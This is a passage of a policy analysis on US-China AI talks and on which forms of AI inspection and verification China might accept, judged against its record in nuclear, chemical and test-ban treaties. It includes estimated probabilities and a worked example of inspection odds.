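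The complaint may have been partly a way to promote Chinese chips. The United States later allowed sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Still, the fear of hidden monitoring had some basis. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

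The H20 dispute is good evidence that China will resist monitoring hardware designed and controlled by the United States alone. It is much weaker evidence about devices that both countries design and examine, because nobody has offered China any. China hosts sensors for the test-ban treaty, but Chinese institutions operate them, whereas a tracking function in the H20 would have served a foreign company or government from inside machines that Chinese companies had bought.

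### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government offered the other a way to check this.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, but the White House made no formal announcement at first, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* judged that the two sides seemed to have begun discussing safety protocols without agreeing on any. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments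 worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

The dialogue began in New York on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A trade forum lets officials link AI to tariffs and chips, which may not help the safety talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that because the two countries compete over hardware, military uses and talent, worries about intent, access and verification could easily disrupt any discussion of AI safety.

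At the September meeting the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

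Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share, as the Greek technology magazine InfoCom noted. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), claims that the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident is serious enough. According to the commentary, China insists on equal terms so that the United States can't set the threshold alone. This is an outsider's account, but it fits China's conduct in the chemical and test-ban talks, where it tried to stop one country from triggering an inspection on its own judgement.

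The same commentary connects the channel to a CNN report of 18 September. According to the report, an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the error. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has publicly linked the episode to the talks. If the report is right, the case resembles the Yinhe affair of 1993, except that the Americans found their mistake before any search. An incident channel could help in such a case if the accuser used it before sending troops.

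China and the United States have a poor record of using direct lines of communication. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about an AI alert system because it requires only that both sides recognise a shared vulnerability. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the two countries will use it effectively and points out that it leaves out private companies. That omission matters because a company would normally know about an accident in its laboratory before its government did.

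The United States may be as reluctant as China to go further. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was leading by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Inspection on equal terms would have to include American laboratories, and his remark suggests he would refuse that.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest thing to verification that the two governments have discussed publicly. Each would learn how the other tests its models, but would still have to trust the other's results. The arrangement fits what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington,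 calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, and China had objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that people always control it. The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's account of the meeting mentioned human control but no limits on military systems.

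Neither side has explained how it would monitor compliance with this understanding (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be very hard. A satellite can detect a missile launch but not whether an officer or a program chose the target. An inspector would need the command system's records, which neither army would willingly show the other.

The two governments had promised to hold an AI dialogue in November, separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had set the dialogue for 27 November. There is no public account of the dialogue or any agreement from it, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

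### The joint paper of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that runs meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published the most direct Chinese-American discussion of AI inspection so far. Twelve researchers from China and the West wrote it, including Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. At one of the forum's meetings, in Venice in September 2024, participants including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao had already called for research on how to verify claims about AI safety.

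*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers what the two countries' past cooperation makes possible and what its limits are. The encouraging cases include Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018, where Chinese and American specialists worked with the IAEA to convert Chinese-built research reactors from weapons-grade fuel to a safer kind, and the old fuel went back to China. Both governments wanted this result, though, and the reactors were in third countries. Exchanges between the two countries' own weapons laboratories ended in 1999 amid American fears of espionage.

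Shih and colleagues then ask how governments can turn broad goals, such as developing AI responsibly, into claims that somebody can check. For example, a company might claim that it used fewer than a stated number of chips between January and June. In principle, somebody could check this by comparing the company's records with its electricity use and an inventory of its machines.

They discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary.

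- Oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory would be one example. They can follow up on surprises, but they may also learn secrets.
- Proof-based verification would let a developer demonstrate a specific fact. The cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues describe, which show that nobody has changed a piece of data, would seem to belong here. They reveal very little, but they can only establish claims that somebody has defined precisely in advance.
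- Infrastructure-based verification would use the computing equipment and the buildings around it, for instance through power meters that both countries would have to trust.

The last of these raises the problem that China complained about in the Nvidia dispute. To address it, Shih and colleagues consider how researchers could develop verification tools that both countries trust. If engineers from both sides had designed a power meter together and taken it apart, China would have less reason to suspect a back door. Even then, each side would need some assurance that the meter in the data centre was identical to the one its engineers had examined.

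The paper cautions that these mechanisms are at different stages of maturity. It says that finding arrangements that are practical and acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and the AI industry. The paper is meant as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may need more ambitious checks.

The paper is not the policy of either government, and no ministry has endorsed it. Chinese scholars' participation shows that they can discuss inspection openly with Americans. This is useful because officials sometimes let scholars explore an idea before the government takes a position. But their participation is a poor guide to what the government will do. For example, Chinese scientists' earlier work with Americans on confirming warheads has not led to any official offer.

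## Which kinds of AI inspection does the record suggest China would accept?

No government has publicly asked China to open a data centre or an AI laboratory to foreign inspectors, so any forecast has to rest on how China has treated inspectors in other fields. Each percentage in the table is a rough chance that China would agree if the United States offered the same access to its own sites within the next five years. That offer is doubtful, given President Trump's remark in September 2026 that a country in the lead doesn't open up. The percentages are judgements, and someone who knew the same history could reasonably move most of them by 15 points.

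| Form of inspection | Nearest precedent | Chance that China agrees | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Missile-launch notices to Russia | Agreed in outline in 2026 | High for signing, low for use |
| Declarations of large civilian training runs | Chemical plant declarations | 60 per cent | Medium |
| Visits to data centres that China chooses to list | 1988 nuclear agreement | 60 per cent | Medium |
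| Visits to data centres on a compulsory list | Routine chemical inspections | 30 per cent | Medium |
| Evaluators with staff-level access to a laboratory | American audit inspections | 10 per cent | Medium |
| Jointly designed monitoring devices | Test-ban stations | 35 per cent | Low |
| American-designed monitoring devices | Nvidia H20 dispute | 5 per cent | High |
| Short-notice visits to undeclared sites | Chemical challenge inspections | 15 per cent | Low |

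### Notices and declarations

A government that sends an incident notice shares one fact with a rival and chooses when to share it. China already warns Russia of missile launches on these terms, and in September 2026 it agreed to a channel with the United States for AI incidents. Whether China would use the channel is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that ten days before the next talks were due, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

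A government can also give notice only of incidents it knows about. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the United States and China do not currently supply the information such a channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents. In China, several agencies share oversight, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the state planning commission. China could therefore join in good faith and still have little information to send.

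China would probably insist on deciding which of its own incidents were serious and on keeping the notices confidential. Its handling of the COVID-19 data suggests that it would be slowest to report accidents that embarrassed it. It might also stop responding during a dispute over Taiwan, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024. The United States can also cause delays. The two armed forces discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2–3 November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because of differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

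China declares its chemical plants every year, which is a stronger precedent for declaring AI training runs. It has also volunteered information that no treaty required, as when it offered in 1991 to report its nuclear trade.

China would probably want its government to make any AI declarations, other governments to keep them confidential, and its armed forces to be exempt. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US-China understanding on human control of military AI appears in no written statement from the November talks, which is a poor sign for any wider scope. A voluntary scheme might also lapse, as China's plutonium declarations did.

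China would find it much easier to declare a training run than to accept a limit on its size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. Beijing would presumably see a limit on training as such a measure unless it held back American companies more than Chinese ones.

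### Ten data centres, four on the list

China has let inspectors into listed nuclear plants and declared chemical plants, but under very different rules. The choice between those rules would matter a lot for a hypothetical state with ten large data centres, each with 100,000 AI chips.

Suppose a state has AI chips at ten sites and accepts inspection under rules copied from China's 1988 nuclear agreement. The state lists four of the sites, and an agency selects one of the four. Inspectors count 100,000 chips there, which matches the state's report, but they have checked only a tenth of the state's chips.

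They learn a little from the visit about the other three centres on the list. The state did not know which of the four the agency would pick, so it had some reason to keep all of them presentable. But the state does not have to report what is in a centre until the agency selects that centre, and it can remove a centre from the list by giving notice.

Inspectors learn nothing about the six unlisted centres, and the agency may not know they exist. A state with something to hide would have put it in those centres, so the visit would go equally well whether or not the state was honest.

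Now suppose the rules follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state must declare every centre above a certain size, so all ten appear with their numbers of chips, and it cannot withdraw one to keep inspectors out. The agency visits three a year, chosen at random. If the state has understated the chips at one centre, and any visit there would expose this:

chance of catching it within n years = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

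The agency has a 30 per cent chance of visiting any given centre in the first year and about an 83 per cent chance of doing so within five years. If the state has understated two centres, the agency has a 53 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year. Under the nuclear rules the chance would be zero, because the state would have left those centres off its list. Three clean visits under the chemical rules are therefore evidence about the seven centres that inspectors did not see.

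Advance notice would weaken a chip count less than a chemical inspection. Chemical plants get two to five days' notice, and in that time a state that wanted to empty a data centre of 100,000 chips would have to move 12,500 heavy servers, each holding eight chips. But it could easily stop a training run and erase the logs, so inspectors would learn how many chips were there and little about how they had been used.

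Even under the chemical rules, if the state declared nine data centres and hid a tenth, visits to the nine would not reveal it. Somebody would have to notice that the state had bought a million chips and declared only 900,000, or spot the building from a satellite. A rival could then request a challenge inspection, for which the nuclear rules have no equivalent.

China would probably offer AI inspections similar to its nuclear ones. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the IAEA's work in China as a useful precedent for AI governance. That work shows that regulators inside Party-led ministries can work with foreign inspectors for decades. But it is a bad model for checking what a country is doing, because the inspected side decides what is on the list of sites open to inspection.

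China did accept compulsory lists for chemicals, which is why the second version has a realistic chance. But it was giving up chemical weapons, so an honest declaration of its industry exposed little that it valued militarily, whereas it has no plans to give up AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that governments could live with disclosing the locations of data centres, since nearly all of them disclosed their nuclear energy sites and the Americans and Soviets even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. China did disclose its nuclear energy sites, but it has never told a rival where its nuclear weapons are, so it would probably resist listing any data centre that the army used.

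The inspectors' nationality could also cause a dispute. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, bilateral agreements had the two sides inspect each other 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors almost half the time. If a Chinese-American agreement followed that pattern, American officials would inspect Chinese data centres. China has accepted mutual inspection of its troops, but only with its northern neighbours. Its foreign ministry says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, although it is also willing to talk directly to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China would probably ask for international inspectors and a right to reject individuals.

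### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the United States and China could agree to slow AI development without waiting for futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This may be the quickest route technically, but it is close to the hardest politically, because an evaluator who works beside a company's staff sees records that no official has reviewed. China resisted giving foreigners that kind of access in Wuhan, and for more than a decade it resisted giving them access to its audit firms' working papers.

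The audit dispute is also the best reason to think China might change its mind, because it allowed full inspections once its companies faced removal from American stock exchanges by a known date. Nobody has identified a threat that would put similar pressure on Chinese AI laboratories.

China would be more likely to accept a weaker version, with perhaps a two-in-five chance. Foreign evaluators would run an agreed set of tests on a finished model in a room China controlled, with Chinese officials present and no copies leaving the building. The tests could show whether the model had specific dangerous capabilities, but not whether the company had a more capable model it hadn't disclosed.

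China would first have to decide who at home could test its most advanced models. Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", according to Asia Society. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene article that closely follows Lee and Hedlin's, adds that many of the best-qualified Chinese experts work in research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. For now, the government has sent officials from the internet regulator and the planning commission into laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced systems. China seems unlikely to give foreigners access that it has not given its own experts.

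The United States would struggle to staff such an exchange too. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

Demand for inside access may grow anyway. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. If it does, outsiders will no longer be able to download those models and test them without permission.

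### Devices that neither side has to trust

The Nvidia dispute suggests that China would judge a monitoring device largely by who designed and controlled it.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. They would establish whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The paper adds that the same methods could help to monitor future international agreements. That may be technically true, but China would have reason to distrust a device that began as a tool for enforcing American export controls. Chinese suspicion extends to software too, as MacCarthy reports that the authorities told users to uninstall the American company Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allowed American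 surveillance.

Published proposals try to reduce what inspection reveals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips that shields a calculation from everyone, including the machine's owner. A developer supplies its model, an evaluator supplies secret test questions, and both review the code beforehand. The chip runs the test and releases only the result. The Board cautions that a state could probably break this protection.

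Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* starts from claims that a government might want to check, such as the claim that a group of machines is only running finished models and not training new ones. Inspectors would get evidence for that claim but not the model, the training data, customers' data or unrelated details of the building.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is testing one such method, recomputation, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Equipment on the network copies the traffic, and a separate trusted machine can repeat some of the work to check whether the results match the declared model. Lucid Computing, a startup, lets a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish both the failures and the successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in this technology, and both companies are testing on American-designed chips. A Chinese official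 could reasonably say that neither pilot addresses the fear of a back door.

These methods answer some of China's past objections much better than others. In the chemical weapons talks, China worried that inspectors would learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Confidential computing protects against this better than a shroud over a machine, if both sides trust the chip. Joint audits of the hardware and software, which the Advisory Board recommends, and neutral data centres partly answer the objection about back doors. China and the United States have tried neither, so confidence here should be low.

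No device can settle China's complaint that a powerful state may use inspection as a pretext. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could turn verification mechanisms to harmful ends. Privacy technology also can't hide a weakness that inspectors are measuring. An exact count of China's chips, for example, would show how far behind it was. Inspectors could reveal less by confirming only that the total was below a ceiling, but the two governments would have to agree on that ceiling.

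### Visits to places nobody declared

China has accepted short-notice inspection of undeclared sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention and, in a weaker form, near its northern borders. It signed the nuclear test ban only after raising the number of votes needed to approve an inspection. The test ban is probably the closest precedent for AI, because Chinese leaders are likely to value advanced AI more like nuclear weapons than chemical ones. China would want a council to approve each inspection, with enough seats for friendly countries to make American-led requests hard to pass. It would almost certainly reject an agreement that let American officials start an inspection based on their own intelligence.

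An agreement on paper would be weak evidence of actual access, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this is partly because suspected violators often have a great power as a patron, which China, a great power itself, does not need.

Nobody has asked China what it thinks of the automatic triggers they propose, such as unexplained electricity use, but these might suit it better than an American accusation would. The triggers would apply the same threshold to both countries and could use data each had agreed to supply. But China would lose the chance to persuade a council to vote against an inspection, and an undeclared data centre might not be connected to any meter the inspectorate could read.

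Harack and colleagues note that proving a negative is harder than proving a positive, and even a good trigger would not remove this difficulty. China could open every building a rival named and still be unable to show that it had no others. If companies learn to train large models across many small data centres, as Harack and colleagues assume to be cautious, a rival would have far more buildings to suspect.

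### How well do old treaties predict AI?

There are about ten cases to forecast from, and they overlap because several involve the same officials and the same rivalry with the United States. This is a reason to distrust any estimate close to zero or 100 per cent, though it does not make acceptance more or less likely. The exception is an estimate for an American-designed tracking device, because China reacted to almost exactly that in 2025.

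China is less likely to accept inspection now than when it made most of its commitments. That was before 2003, under leaders who seem to have wanted foreign technology and approval more than their successors do. China has not joined a new agreement that lets foreigners inspect its armed forces since 1997, though governments have offered it few new inspection agreements. More recently it refused a second COVID-19 mission and suspended nuclear talks. But it has kept up its older commitments, including the chemical and border inspections, which suggests that getting China to sign is the hard part and that it would probably allow routine visits once it had signed.

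A stronger China could be more or less willing to accept inspection. It needs American approval less than it did in 1997. It is also less vulnerable, which should make openness less risky, but its growing nuclear arsenal has not made it more open so far. On balance, its greater strength slightly lowers the odds that it would accept inspection.

Chemical manufacturers have trade secrets, as AI developers do, and have received hundreds of inspections in China without any public dispute over theft. But a thief could gain more from an AI developer, because someone who copies a trained model has nearly everything that made it valuable, while someone who steals a chemical company's secrets still needs a factory. This makes China less likely to accept evaluators inside laboratories but barely affects its willingness to accept chip counts. The risk of theft may worry the Americans more than the Chinese.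 On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' outputs on a large scale to train their own, according to The Straits Times. China called the accusation groundless.

China's weaker position in chips has mixed effects on what it would accept. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", TechRadar reports, and China still buys some from abroad. That dependence gives foreign suppliers some leverage for now, which makes China more likely to accept visits to the data centres that house their chips. Being behind also gives China a reason to avoid exact declarations and to refuse any limit that would freeze the gap, as it refuses equal limits on warheads. It would find a limit that bound the leading country first more attractive.

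No AI treaty gives China the privileged status it has under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China could not cite an existing legal right to different treatment, and other governments would have less reason to be satisfied with a voluntary list of sites. Weak inspections like those China accepts under the nuclear treaty are therefore less likely to be enough for a deal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has joined and which imposes equal duties on all members, is the more relevant precedent. China might still prefer an arrangement in which the two leading AI powers checked each other lightly and restricted everyone else more tightly, although it has spent years criticising exclusive groups.

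Baker advises starting with a limited system and strengthening it later, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all replaced weaker ones. China's history gives only modest support for this. China has lengthened its list of nuclear facilities open to inspection since 2004, but it can still withdraw any of them. Its strictest routine obligations came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required declarations from every member from the start. If governments begin with a voluntary list for AI, China could be content to keep it voluntary.
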